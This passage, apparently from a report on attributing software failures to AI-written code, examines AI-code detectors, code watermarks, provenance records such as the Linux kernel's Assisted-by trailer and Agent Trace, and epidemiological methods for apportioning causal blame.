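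Most of the signal again came from the commit messages. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same project and month, the AUC of their main detector fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing. A detector trained without Claude Code commits also did poorly, scoring 0.702 or 0.524 depending on the method. With no special training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did about as well as the purpose-built detectors when given the message and the code.

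Commit styles also change. The score for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer of its commits carried a standard template, but it later recovered. People now write longer commit messages and make larger edits than they did before coding agents arrived. An investigator who compared a suspect commit with human work from 2020 could mistake a general change in habits for evidence of AI.

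### Watermarks

A statistical watermark is a pattern that a model's developer builds into the model's output. Unlike a trailer, it is in the code itself, so it could remain after someone pastes the code into a file and commits it under their own name.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green. The division changes at every step, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can recompute the divisions and count the green tokens. Ordinary text has about half, while watermarked text has more. For *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the evidence is

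z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T / 2)

A score above 4 arises by chance about once in 30,000 unmarked texts.

Suppose the watermark makes 80% of tokens green wherever the model has a real choice. In 200 tokens of free prose, about 160 will be green, which gives a decisive score of 8.5. Code gives the model fewer choices. After `for i in`, only a few continuations make sense, and forcing a green one could break the program. If only one token in five is a real choice, the watermark affects 40 tokens and makes 32 of them green. About half of the other 160 will be green by chance, which brings the total to 112 and gives a score of 1.7. About one unmarked text in 22 would score that high. At this rate, the code would need about 1,100 tokens to reach a score of 4. Many faulty changes are much shorter, such as the single changed word behind the sketch.dev outages, which no watermark could have identified.

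A detector can do better by ignoring the forced tokens. With 32 of the remaining 40 tokens green, the score rises to 3.8. But the detector must then work out which tokens were free, usually by running a language model over the code, and it still needs enough of those tokens.

Reformatting and renaming remove much of the watermark that remains. The free choices in code are mostly names, comments and layout, which programmers and their tools routinely change. Many teams run an automatic formatter before every commit. Renaming a variable changes its token everywhere it appears, and also changes how the watermark divides the possible tokens that come next, so both the name and the token after it match the watermark only by chance. These edits don't alter what the program does, and programmers can make them without intending to hide who wrote it. A missing watermark is not evidence of human authorship,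 since the code may come from a model that never had one.

### What a detector's verdict is worth

A detector's accuracy doesn't say how far to trust its verdict on a particular change. That also depends on how common AI-written code was to begin with. Let *p* be the share of changes that are AI-written, *a* the share of AI-written changes that the detector labels "AI", and *h* the share of human-written changes that it labels "human". By Bayes' theorem:

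Chance that an "AI" verdict is right = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

Chance that a "human" verdict is right = (1 − p)h ÷ [(1 − p)h + p(1 − a)]

If AI wrote 750 of a company's 1,000 code changes and people wrote the other 250, a detector that is 90% accurate on both kinds would correctly label 675 of the AI-written changes and 225 of the human-written ones. It would mislabel 75 AI-written changes as human and 25 human-written changes as AI. Its "AI" labels would therefore be right 675 times out of 700, or about 96% of the time, and its "human" labels 225 times out of 300, or 75%.

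The same detector gives very different results elsewhere:

| Share of changes that are AI-written | "AI" verdict is right | "Human" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 36% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 96% | 75% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

The first row explains most of the gap between the two studies. AgenTag's 0.89 comes from a sample that was half AI-written, while Horikawa and colleagues tested on one that was 5.9% AI-written. At that rate, even a detector with 90% accuracy would be wrong about most of the commits it flagged as AI-written.

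In a company that writes most of its code with AI, a detector's "human" verdict is less reliable than its "AI" verdict. If AI wrote 75% of the code, an "AI" verdict would be right 96% of the time, which is 21 points better than guessing "AI" every time. A company that relied on a "human" verdict to deny that AI was involved in an outage would be wrong one time in four.

No detector in the study of 7.8 million commits came close to 90% accuracy on both agents' commits and human ones. The best one caught 49.7% of agents' commits, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of human commits. If those rates held at a company where AI wrote 75% of changes, an "AI" verdict would be right 96% of the time, but a "human" verdict would be right only 38% of the time.

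The share *p* is uncertain. Google's 75% covers all its new code, and AI may write a larger share of the tests than of the payment system. An investigator needs the share for changes like the faulty one, and the company may not know it. Running a second detector helps less if both detectors rely on long commit messages, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

The formula also assumes that every change has one kind of author. In the subscription example, a perfect detector would label Chloe's commit "AI" because an agent renamed the variables. It would give the same label to Ana's second commit, where the fault began. Neither "AI" nor "human" would be right for Ben's commit, which contains a human edit to a line that was mostly the chatbot's.

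## Proposals for recording AI authorship in the code's history

Detecting who wrote a piece of code after the fact involves guesswork. The alternative is to save a provenance record as the code is written, showing which person, tool or model produced which part. An editor or agent can supply that information with little extra work while it is making the change. The proposals fall into four groups.

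| Record | What it holds | Who makes it, and when | Smallest unit it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | That an AI helped, and sometimes which one | The developer or agent, when committing | A commit |
| Line record | Which lines came from a person, an AI or both | The editor or agent, while editing | A line |
| Stored session | Prompts, replies, commands and test results | The agent, while working | A single edit |
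| Signed attestation | The sessions, models and reviewers behind a change | A separate logging program, once the commit exists | A commit |

### Trailers in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel adopted a trailer for AI help in early 2026, and its maintainers agreed to drop it that October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) traces the idea to July 2025. Contributors who used an AI tool had to add a line in this format:

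`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The documentation's example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, where the last two words name programs that check C code for mistakes. Laurent Pinchart (2026) quoted the old text in a reply on the kernel's mailing list. According to that text, leaving the line out could "impede the acceptance" of a contribution.

By July 2026 the developers were arguing about whether the line was useful. Christian Brauner (2026), in a patch titled *coding-assistants*, objected that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. The patch shortened the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`, for "large language model". An intermediate copy of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* uses this wording. Theodore Ts'o, whom Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) quoted on the list, argued against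 requiring names because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. Jeff Layton wanted to remove the rule because not everyone followed it and it wasn't clear what the information was for.

Other developers wanted the tag to hold more. David Hildenbrand (2026) complained on the list that a missing tag left it unclear whether anyone had used a model, and that even a tag didn't show how the model had been used. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) had found it easy to make an agent add those details, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. In a second message, Brauner (2026) quoted a suggested scale that ran from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". He preferred to let each part of the kernel set its own rule.

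The maintainers settled the matter at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. In the version then in development, 1,884 of the 18,533 changes, or about 10%, carried the tag. The maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. According to Linux Stans, some contributors had never read the rule, while others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, worried that a compulsory tag would scare people away from the tools. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, said the project should enforce the rule or drop it.

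With so few changes tagged, a missing tag was very weak evidence that AI had not been used. If AI had helped with half of all changes, it would have helped with 44% of the untagged ones, and if it had helped with 90% of all changes, it would have helped with 89% of the untagged ones. In September Torvalds had joked that AI was easy to blame for an oversized test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether AI was involved. In practice, counting the tags would have given only a minimum number of AI-assisted changes.

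The removal was still a proposal on 16 October, when Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) appeared. The latest copy of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag or includes a section on attribution. It still forbids AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

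Pinchart noted in July that contributors are still asked to say when they used such tools, under a separate document on generated content that stays in place. Attendees at the Prague meeting suggested putting this disclosure in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. But Git doesn't store the cover letter with the commit, so an investigator would have to find the email in the mailing list's archive and match it to the code. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether they came from AI-generated code. That complaint is fair, although nobody could readily tell this for most changes under the old rule either.

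Tags may be even harder to introduce in other projects. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes the kernel as an exception among open-source projects, most of which have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. Under a ban, tagging the work as AI-generated gets it rejected, and a contributor who omits the tag loses nothing unless somebody notices.

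### Records for individual lines

A trailer covers a whole commit, even if an AI wrote only three of its 300 lines. *Agent Trace*, a format proposed by the maker of the Cursor code editor, records authorship for individual lines. It labels each contribution as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Version 0.1.0 dates from January 2026 and is still a request for comments.

Suppose that Ana, from the subscription example, had asked an agent in her editor to write the renewal line instead of pasting it from a chatbot. A shortened record, with invented values, might look like this:

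```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-02T10:15:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "4e8a91c" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "billing.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the saved chat)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "(model and version)" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 42, "end_line": 42 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The record shows that an AI wrote line 42 of `billing.py` in commit `4e8a91c`, and it links to the conversation. An investigator finds the commit that last changed the line, looks up its record and opens the conversation. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* demonstrates these steps and warns about what happens when someone rewrites the commit that a record refers to. Classmethod uses Jujutsu, an alternative to Git's own commands. Jujutsu gives each change an identifier that stays the same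 when someone rewrites the commit.

The "mixed" label covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. Ben's hand edit to the chatbot's line and an agent's renaming of variables in a line Ana typed would therefore get the same label, and an investigator would need the earlier records to see who introduced the fault. Text pasted from a chatbot in a browser is even harder to trace, because the editor records only that Ana pasted something. Labeling it "unknown" would be accurate but wouldn't help the investigator.

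Agent Trace doesn't specify where to keep the records. The open-source tool git-ai uses Git notes, which annotate a commit without changing it. *agentdiff 0.1.30*, the documentation of another open-source tool, describes signed records kept inside the repository. These records hold the agent's name, the model, the exact lines and an excerpt of the prompt. The tool works with Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Copilot and several other agents.

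Adoption seems to be at an early stage. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated the format "Assess" in its *Agent Trace* entry (2026) and reported early interest from teams that want better traceability. Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel, Amp, OpenCode and Google's Jules as backers. Backing a format is a much smaller commitment than switching it on for every customer, and the list doesn't show how many repositories contain any records.

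### Stored sessions

A line record can show that an AI wrote the renewal line, but not what Ana asked for or which tests the agent ran. The session contains that information. Leith's study of the Claude-written tool shows how much an investigator can recover from sessions. The published history includes 25 sessions with 678 user instructions.

Leith first traced each block of code to the commit that created it. Git can lose a block's origin when only part of a file moves, the most common kind of reorganisation in this project, so Leith's program searches the older file for the same text. If the text is too short or common to identify, the program looks for the name of the surrounding function, then checks that the same commit changed both the old and new files. If several functions share the name, the program reports failure instead of picking one. Adding the search by function name cut the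 share of untraceable blocks from 11.4% to 0.4%.

Leith then searched the session transcripts for the command that made each commit and the instructions that led to it. This connects a line of code to a request, though sometimes loosely, because 46% of the instructions asked for more than one thing. Because of what Leith calls imperfect record keeping, the analysis of coding errors covers only the 105 code-generation events that had a full transcript. An ordinary team would probably lose more of its records than this project did, since a researcher meant to publish this project's history.

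Transcripts also need some interpretation. A failed test followed by an edit and a passing test can mean that the agent corrected a mistake, but Claude sometimes broke working code on purpose to check that a test would fail, and then restored it. Only the surrounding text distinguished the two cases. Leith had a language model sort them, and a person who checked the episodes it classed as defects found two errors.

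*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) instead stores selected parts of the work in a database. Its agent writes a program, tests it and repairs whatever fails. For each snippet of code that a repair changes, the database saves the failed test, the error text, the round of testing and the model's explanation. It never overwrites an old entry. When a snippet moves, its new entry points to the old one, so its history is kept. In 30 small programming tasks, about three in ten snippets had at least one repair on record.

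The absence of repairs to a snippet shows only that no test made the agent change it, but Alssadi and colleagues take it to mean that the model wrote the snippet correctly the first time. Ana's renewal line works for every start date except 29 February, so unless a test used that date, its history would show no repairs.

The model writes the saved explanations, and they can be wrong. Leith checked similar statements by Claude and found that 89.3% of those diagnosing the root cause of a problem were accurate. An investigator can use an explanation in the database to decide where to look, but still has to check it.

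Developers disagree about whether code reviewers need to see the history of AI use. Exarhakos and colleagues built EvoGraph, an editor plugin that saves the code and the chat together and traces each change to its prompt. One of their interviewees said the AI history would show which sections to look at more closely. Another thought it could be too complicated for a reviewer, and didn't much care where code came from if it worked. After an outage, the code has stopped working, so an investigator has more reason to read the history.

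Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, propose one format for recording both which code an agent produced and the conversation that led to it.

### Signed attestations

Anyone with access to a trailer or an ordinary database can alter it. An attestation is a statement about something that has already happened, signed so that later changes to it are detectable. Software companies already use attestations to protect the path from source code to finished program. In-toto, a standard framework for attestations, identifies the subject of each statement by a digest, a short code computed from the subject's contents that changes if the contents do. SLSA, another standard, uses the same structure to record how a build system produced a program.

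Kainan and Hershman point out that such build records don't link an agent's session to the commit it affected. Their proposal, Agentic Process Evidence, adds the link in four steps:

1. A program attached to the coding tool logs each session, including the prompts, replies, commands and results.
2. Once the commit exists, the program signs a statement that names the commit, the model, the accountable person and any reviewers. The statement also contains a digest of each session log.
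3. A registry stores the statement and the logs.
4. Before the change can merge or go to production, an automatic check looks for the statement. It blocks the change if the statement is missing, the signature is invalid or a log doesn't match its digest.

In their worked example, an engineer called Ada uses an agent to limit how often customers can call an ordering service. The statement for her commit lists three sessions in Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.8, the ticket that described the task, and the company's coding guidelines. It also names Ada as both owner and reviewer. A reader can therefore see that nobody else reviewed the work at that stage, but not how carefully Ada read it.

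Kainan and Hershman say the signature shows who produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true or complete. If Ada had opened a second agent that the logging program didn't cover, that agent's work would be missing from a validly signed statement. Agents also must not have access to the signing key or be able to rewrite their own logs. The paper describes a design and reports no results from using it. Both authors work for JFrog, which sells software registries.

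The Linux Foundation's TRACE standard has a similar name to Agent Trace but a different purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes it as a specification for records of what an agent did, backed by the hardware it ran on. According to Kainan and Hershman, TRACE describes an agent's run without tying it to a commit, so by itself it wouldn't identify the author of a faulty change.

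A signature also becomes invalid if the signed content changes. In April 2026 a kernel contributor withdrew a proposed `Acted-By` trailer that would have signed the state of the code. Kernel developers email their patches, and maintainers apply them to code that has usually changed since the patch was written. In a mailing list reply, Blake (2026) accepted that this would invalidate the signatures on most submissions.

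### One line through three edits

Suppose Ana's agent writes the renewal line and her team uses all four kinds of record. On the same branch, Ben moves the function by hand from `billing.py` to a new file, `renewals.py`. The team then squashes the branch into a single commit on the main codebase. A year later, another team copies `renewals.py` into its own repository.

| Record | After Ben moves the function | After the squash merge | After the copy |
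|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Still on Ana's commit, but plain `git blame` shows Ben's | Survives only if the new message includes it, and then covers Ben's work too | Lost |
| Line record | Still gives the old file and line number | Refers to a commit that isn't in the main history, unless a tool updates it | Lost |
| Stored session | Intact | Intact, but any link through the old commit fails | Intact in the first team's archive, with nothing pointing to it |
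| Signed attestation | Not yet made | Names the new commit and cites the session, but not the line | Stays with the first team's commit |

None of the records still identifies the line after all three edits. The attestation handles the squash best because Kainan and Hershman create it only when the commit reaches the main codebase. They regard earlier local history as noise because developers rewrite it so often. But the attestation covers the whole commit, so an investigator would have to search the session logs to learn that the agent wrote the renewal line and Ben only moved it. Kainan and Hershman suggest adding line-level records, such as Agent Trace's, as future work.

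Tools could fix most of the failures in the first two columns. An editor can follow a moved function the way Leith's program does, and a merge tool can copy old records to the new commit. Copying code into another repository is harder to handle, because the file's history there starts on the day the second team adds it. The simplest remedy is for that team to name the original repository and commit in its commit message. An investigator could then go back to the first team's records, if they have permission to read them.

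### Objections to keeping these records

The kernel's experience suggests that people who expect criticism for using AI won't volunteer the information, and they may also remove it, as OpenClaw's developers did. One proposal is to have the tools create a record automatically for every change, so that having a record doesn't single anyone out. A company can require this of its staff, but an open-source project can't control what volunteers run on their own computers. At the Prague meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should use a `Not-assisted-by` tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would be handy for deciding whom to spend time helping. But nobody could verify such a tag, and contributors would have an obvious reason to misuse it.

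Privacy is a stronger objection to stored sessions than to trailers. A full log contains everything the developer typed and the agent read, which may include passwords or customers' details. Agent Trace reduces the risk by storing a link to the conversation, so the company can restrict who opens it. Under Kainan and Hershman's design, a company can delete a log and keep the signed statement. An investigator could still see which model and people were involved, but would have only a digest in place of the conversation.

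Storage is less of a problem, at least for selective records. A typical TraceCoder database took up 52 to 68 kilobytes, and the largest, from a run of more than two hours, took up 480 kilobytes. At 60 kilobytes each, records of 10,000 changes a day would need about 220 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a laptop. Full transcripts are larger. How long a company keeps its records matters more than their size, because latent defects can outlast a short retention period. If Ana's agent wrote the renewal line in March 2026, the first failure would come on 29 February 2028, and a company that deleted its sessions after a year would no longer have the record.

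Copyright gives developers reasons both for and against recording AI authorship. American law doesn't protect purely AI-generated text, so a developer may worry that a tag shows competitors which parts they can copy. LPAR argues that without records nobody could claim protection for Linux or enforce its licence, because the US Copyright Office asks applicants to say which parts of a work are AI-generated. This overstates the problem, since the guidance LPAR quotes is about what applicants should put on a form, and it lets people claim protection for their own contributions. LPAR also concedes that the courts haven't settled the law. Still, records make it easier to separate a project's human-written code from the rest.

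The last objection is that a tag tells you nothing once AI writes nearly everything. This is almost correct for a tag that says only yes or no. If a share *p* of commits has the tag, the average information in it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The tag is worth a full bit when AI writes half of the commits, 0.47 bits when it writes 90%, and 0.08 bits when it writes 99%. If the tag also says which of four equally common model versions did the work, its value at 99% rises from 0.08 to about 2.06 bits.

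Recording the model version matters because a company may discover that one model keeps making a particular mistake. Of 10,000 commits, 9,900 might be AI-written, and 495 of those might come from the faulty version. With a plain AI tag, engineers would have to recheck all 9,900, but a record of the version would cut that to 495. Kainan and Hershman's registry would support this search because it can list the sessions that used a named model. Their log also has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the one that ran, which can differ.

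Even if AI wrote every line, it would also help an investigator to know how much the agent did without supervision and how closely anyone reviewed the result. Ryabitsev's tag gives part of the first by listing the tasks the model performed. The closeness of review is harder to record, because a reviewer's name looks the same whether they spent an hour on the change or approved it unread. A team could also save the review time and comments, but both are only rough signs of attention. For example, a reviewer can leave a change open while doing something else.

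### Legal duties to mark AI output

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to mark AI output, but it is unclear whether this applies to source code. Article 50 requires companies that provide systems generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. It doesn't mention software, but code is text in the ordinary sense, so a coding agent could fall under the rule. The Article also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, and a company could argue that this covers an autocomplete tool. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary and can't extend the duty beyond the Article.

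Even if Article 50 covers code, this duty falls on the company that provides the AI system. It doesn't require Ana to keep the mark when she commits the code, or her team to preserve it in a squash merge. The Article also requires some publishers to disclose AI-generated text, but only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and a billing routine would rarely qualify.

The Act's logging rules don't fill the gap either. Kainan and Hershman explain that high-risk AI systems must record events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They cover a high-risk system while it is operating and don't automatically extend to the tool that wrote its code. A company that uses an AI system to screen job applicants may therefore have to log what the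 system does, but not which coding agent wrote it.

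## Judging whether AI authorship made the difference

Tracing an outage to an AI-written change doesn't show that AI caused it, because a person's version might have failed too.

### Compared with whose code?

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a smoker develops lung cancer, since some non-smokers develop it too. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a cause of a particular case as something without which the case would not have occurred when it did, if other conditions were the same. By that definition, AI authorship caused an outage if the service would have stayed up if a person had written the change and everything else had been the same.

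It is hard to decide which person to compare the chatbot with. In the subscription example, a chatbot wrote a line that adds a year to the customer's start date. The line crashes for anyone who signs up on 29 February. Many programmers would have written the same thing. The table gives invented odds for four alternatives.

| What happens instead | Chance that the fault still reaches customers | Chance that AI authorship made the difference |
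|---|---|---|
| A specialist in date handling writes the line | 5% | 95% |
| Ana writes it herself, with the usual review | 40% | 60% |
| Ana writes it the night before a launch and nobody reviews it | 60% | 40% |
| The team puts the job off and keeps Ana's original line | 0% | 100% |

The outage and the faulty line are the same in every row. Which row matters depends on why someone is asking. A company deciding whether to keep its coding agents should compare them with the people it would actually assign to the work, working at their usual pace. A customer suing over lost orders would prefer a comparison with the specialist.

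It is unclear what to hold fixed when asking whether a failure would still have happened if a human had written the code. If a reviewer skims a change because an agent wrote it, the skimming is partly an effect of AI authorship, and holding the review fixed leaves that effect out.

The last row is easy to forget because people usually compare an AI-written change with a human-written one rather than with no change at all. Suppose a team ships 100 changes a month, one of which causes an incident. With agents, it ships 300 equally reliable changes and has three incidents a month. The incident rate per change is the same, but two of the three incidents would not have happened without AI. The team also would not have shipped the other 198 changes, and their benefits may well outweigh the harm from the two incidents.

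### Root causes and contributing conditions

Some safety researchers would reject the search for a single cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argued in his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster needs several faults to coincide, and it is a mistake to pick one of them as the root cause. Sidney Dekker, who writes about aviation and other safety-critical work, describes a root cause as the place where the investigators stopped looking.

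The renewal failure fits this view well. The chatbot wrote the incorrect expression, Ana committed it, Ben edited it without noticing the fault, nobody had written a test for leap days, and the program had no way to handle an impossible date. Any of these could go into the report as the root cause, and a company that sells AI tools might prefer to blame the missing test.

But an investigator can accept all of this and still name AI authorship as one of the causes. Rothman and Greenland treat a complete cause as a set of components that together make the outcome inevitable, each necessary to the set. Removing any one component prevents the outcome, so each passes the counterfactual test and can be counted as a cause.

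A failure can have more than one cause, so the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. In one invented example, head and neck cancer develops each year in 12 of every 100,000 people who both smoke and drink, compared with 3 of every 100,000 who only drink and 4 of every 100,000 who only smoke. Without smoking, 9 of the 12 cases would disappear, so smoking accounts for 75% of them. Without alcohol, 8 would disappear, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two figures add up to 142% because some cases need both smoking and alcohol. In the same way, AI authorship could account for 75% of a company's outages and poor testing for 67%, and addressing either would help.

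Finding a fault in one component doesn't necessarily clear another. Fortune (2026) reports Amazon's position that only one in a series of incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI" because Amazon's systems had let a user's error spread too far. Amazon may be right about its systems, but AI would still be a contributing condition if the error wouldn't have occurred without it.

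How strong a cause looks also depends on which factors vary among the cases being compared. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl whose legs turn yellow only if the birds have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and feeds yellow corn to some of the birds will think it comes from diet. Similarly, if all of a company's teams use coding agents but some test their work less well, the company will find that outages follow bad testing. If testing is uniform and only some teams use agents, outages will seem to follow the use of agents, even if the faults are the same.

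### From a failure rate to a share of the blame

Let *s* be the share of changes that AI writes. Let RR, the risk ratio, be the failure rate of AI-written changes divided by that of human-written ones. If a human-written change fails with probability *f*, an AI-written one fails with probability RR × *f*. Faulty AI-written changes then make up *s* × RR × *f* of all changes, and faulty human-written ones make up (1 − *s*) × *f*. The *f* cancels, which leaves

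AI's share of faulty changes = sRR ÷ (sRR + 1 − s)

If *s* = 0.75, Google's figure for new code, and RR = 1, AI writes 75% of the faulty changes even though AI authorship has no effect on the risk of a fault. AI's share of the faulty changes would drop to half only if RR fell to one third.

A better measure of AI's effect is the excess fraction, the share of failures in AI-written changes beyond what people would have produced:

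Excess fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose AI wrote 7,500 of 10,000 changes, and the failure rate is 2% for human-written changes and 3.4% for AI-written ones, a relative risk (RR) of 1.7. The AI-written changes produce 255 failures. People writing the same changes would have produced 150, so the excess is 105, or 41% of the 255.

| RR | AI's share of all faulty changes, if s = 0.75 | Excess fraction among AI's faulty changes |
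|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | none |
| 1 | 75% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 80% | 23% |
| 1.7 | 84% | 41% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% |

As RR increases from 1 to 2, AI's share of the faults barely changes, but the excess fraction rises from zero to one half. Knowing that AI wrote 80% of a company's faulty changes is therefore of little use without an accurate figure for *s*.

The halfway point has some importance in civil courts, which decide on the balance of probabilities. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a rule of thumb in these courts that a risk ratio above 2 indicates causation. A court that applied this rule mechanically to the 255 failures would reject every claim, even though 105 of the failures would not have happened if people had written the code. The ratio can't be used to identify those 105 failures.

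### Why a low ratio doesn't clear AI

The rule of thumb also treats the excess fraction as the probability of causation, which is the chance that a particular failure wouldn't have happened if a person had written the change. The excess fraction is only a lower bound on that probability. For example, if AI would fail on 180 of 10,000 tasks and people on 200, RR is 0.9, but these totals don't show whether AI and people fail on the same tasks.

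| How the mistakes overlap | Both would fail | Only AI would fail | Only people would fail | AI failures that people would have avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 180 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Partly | 100 | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Not at all | 0 | 180 | 200 | 100% |

AI is slightly safer overall in every row, but AI authorship could have caused anywhere from none to all of the failures in AI-written code. For example, an AI that prevents 200 human mistakes and adds 180 new ones is a good tool overall, but it has still caused 180 failures.

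The general argument takes only a few lines. Let *b* be the share of tasks on which both would fail, *a* the share on which only AI would, and *h* the share on which only a person would. AI's failure rate is *a* + *b*, the human rate is *b* + *h*, and RR is the first divided by the second. Then

Probability of causation = a ÷ (a + b) = 1 − b ÷ (a + b) ≥ 1 − (b + h) ÷ (a + b) = 1 − 1/RR

The last expression is the excess fraction in another form. The two sides are equal only if *h* is zero, meaning that AI never avoids a mistake a person would have made. When RR is below 1, the bound is negative and gives no information.

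*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) gives both this lower bound and an upper bound, which here is the human success rate divided by AI's failure rate, capped at 1. Most software changes succeed, so the upper bound will nearly always be 1. An RR of 1.7 therefore puts the probability of causation between 41% and 100%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against the legal mistake of concluding from a ratio below 2 that causation is less likely than not. Such a ratio only fails to establish that causation is more likely than not.

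The excess fraction can also be too low when a cause makes failures happen earlier without adding to their number. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, six more than expected. The radiation may have caused six new cases and not affected the other 18, or it may have brought every case forward by five years and so contributed to all 24. The counts are the same either way. Similarly, if an agent finishes a feature in March that the staff would have finished in September with the same fault, customers suffer the outage six months early, but a year-end count shows no excess.

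All of this assumes that AI and people get comparable tasks. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) formally states this condition as the absence of confounding, such as when an experiment determines who gets the exposure. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices can badly distort the comparison.

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) describes a hypothetical lawsuit in which the excess fraction is far below the probability of causation. In a clinical trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die on a drug and 14 without it, which gives an excess fraction of 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users, which makes the drug look safe. In a group of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, the trial rate implies that 28 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users already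 account for all 28 deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100%.

AI-written changes may fail less often than human-written ones because developers give agents only the work they expect to be easy. Even then, a person doing the same work might have avoided every failure in the AI-written changes.

An investigator with a single case can do better by looking at the fault itself. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that a substantial proportion of the bugs were attributed to hallucination, such as code that refers to a nonexistent object. Other bugs, such as misunderstood requirements and forgotten edge cases, are more like the mistakes developers make. The leap-year bug is a forgotten edge case, so it is weak evidence that AI mattered. The changed word behind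 the sketch.dev outages is stronger evidence, since a person moving the code would have cut and pasted it.

### Google's production code

Google has published the most detailed comparison inside one company. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tracked 3.52 million changes between April 2025 and April 2026 and looked more closely at code in C++, a language common in systems that need to run fast. They describe the company only as a large enterprise, but they list Google as their employer.

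Google's tools logged which feature produced each byte of text as engineers worked, and the researchers carried those labels over to the lines of the submitted version. Autocomplete, chat, agents and automated rewriting count as AI. Some ambiguity remains where a person and a tool edited the same bytes, but the logs are far better evidence than a commit trailer or an AI detector's output.

AI-written C++ changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Reviewers left 1.39 times as many comments on them, and 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before submitting. After submission, engineers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Tran and colleagues conclude that review and automated checks catch the serious errors, and that the lasting burden is in maintenance and computing. Processor use grew to 1.31 times its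 starting level in mostly AI-written functions and 1.25 times in mostly human-written ones. Memory use grew to 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, respectively. This extra load could contribute to an outage and leave investigators no single faulty change to find.

A revert ratio of 0.9 is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't measure outages. Engineers revert changes for many reasons, and they often repair a fault instead of reverting it. The leap-year bug could sit in production for two years without showing up in these figures. The study is also observational, so AI may have had easier or harder work than people, and it pools a year of models without separating the old from the new.

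The choice of unit also matters a good deal. The median AI-written change had 89 changed lines and the median human one had 33. Dividing by those medians gives a rough failure rate per line, which lowers the AI-to-human ratio for build failures from 1.3 to about 0.5. The rate per change is the useful one for deciding whether to accept a change. The rate per line may matter more when deciding how to build a feature, although AI may use more lines for the same job. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with review on GitHub. Whether agents' work got more or less independent review than people's depended on whether the developer who had started the agent was counted as a reviewer.

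### Public repositories

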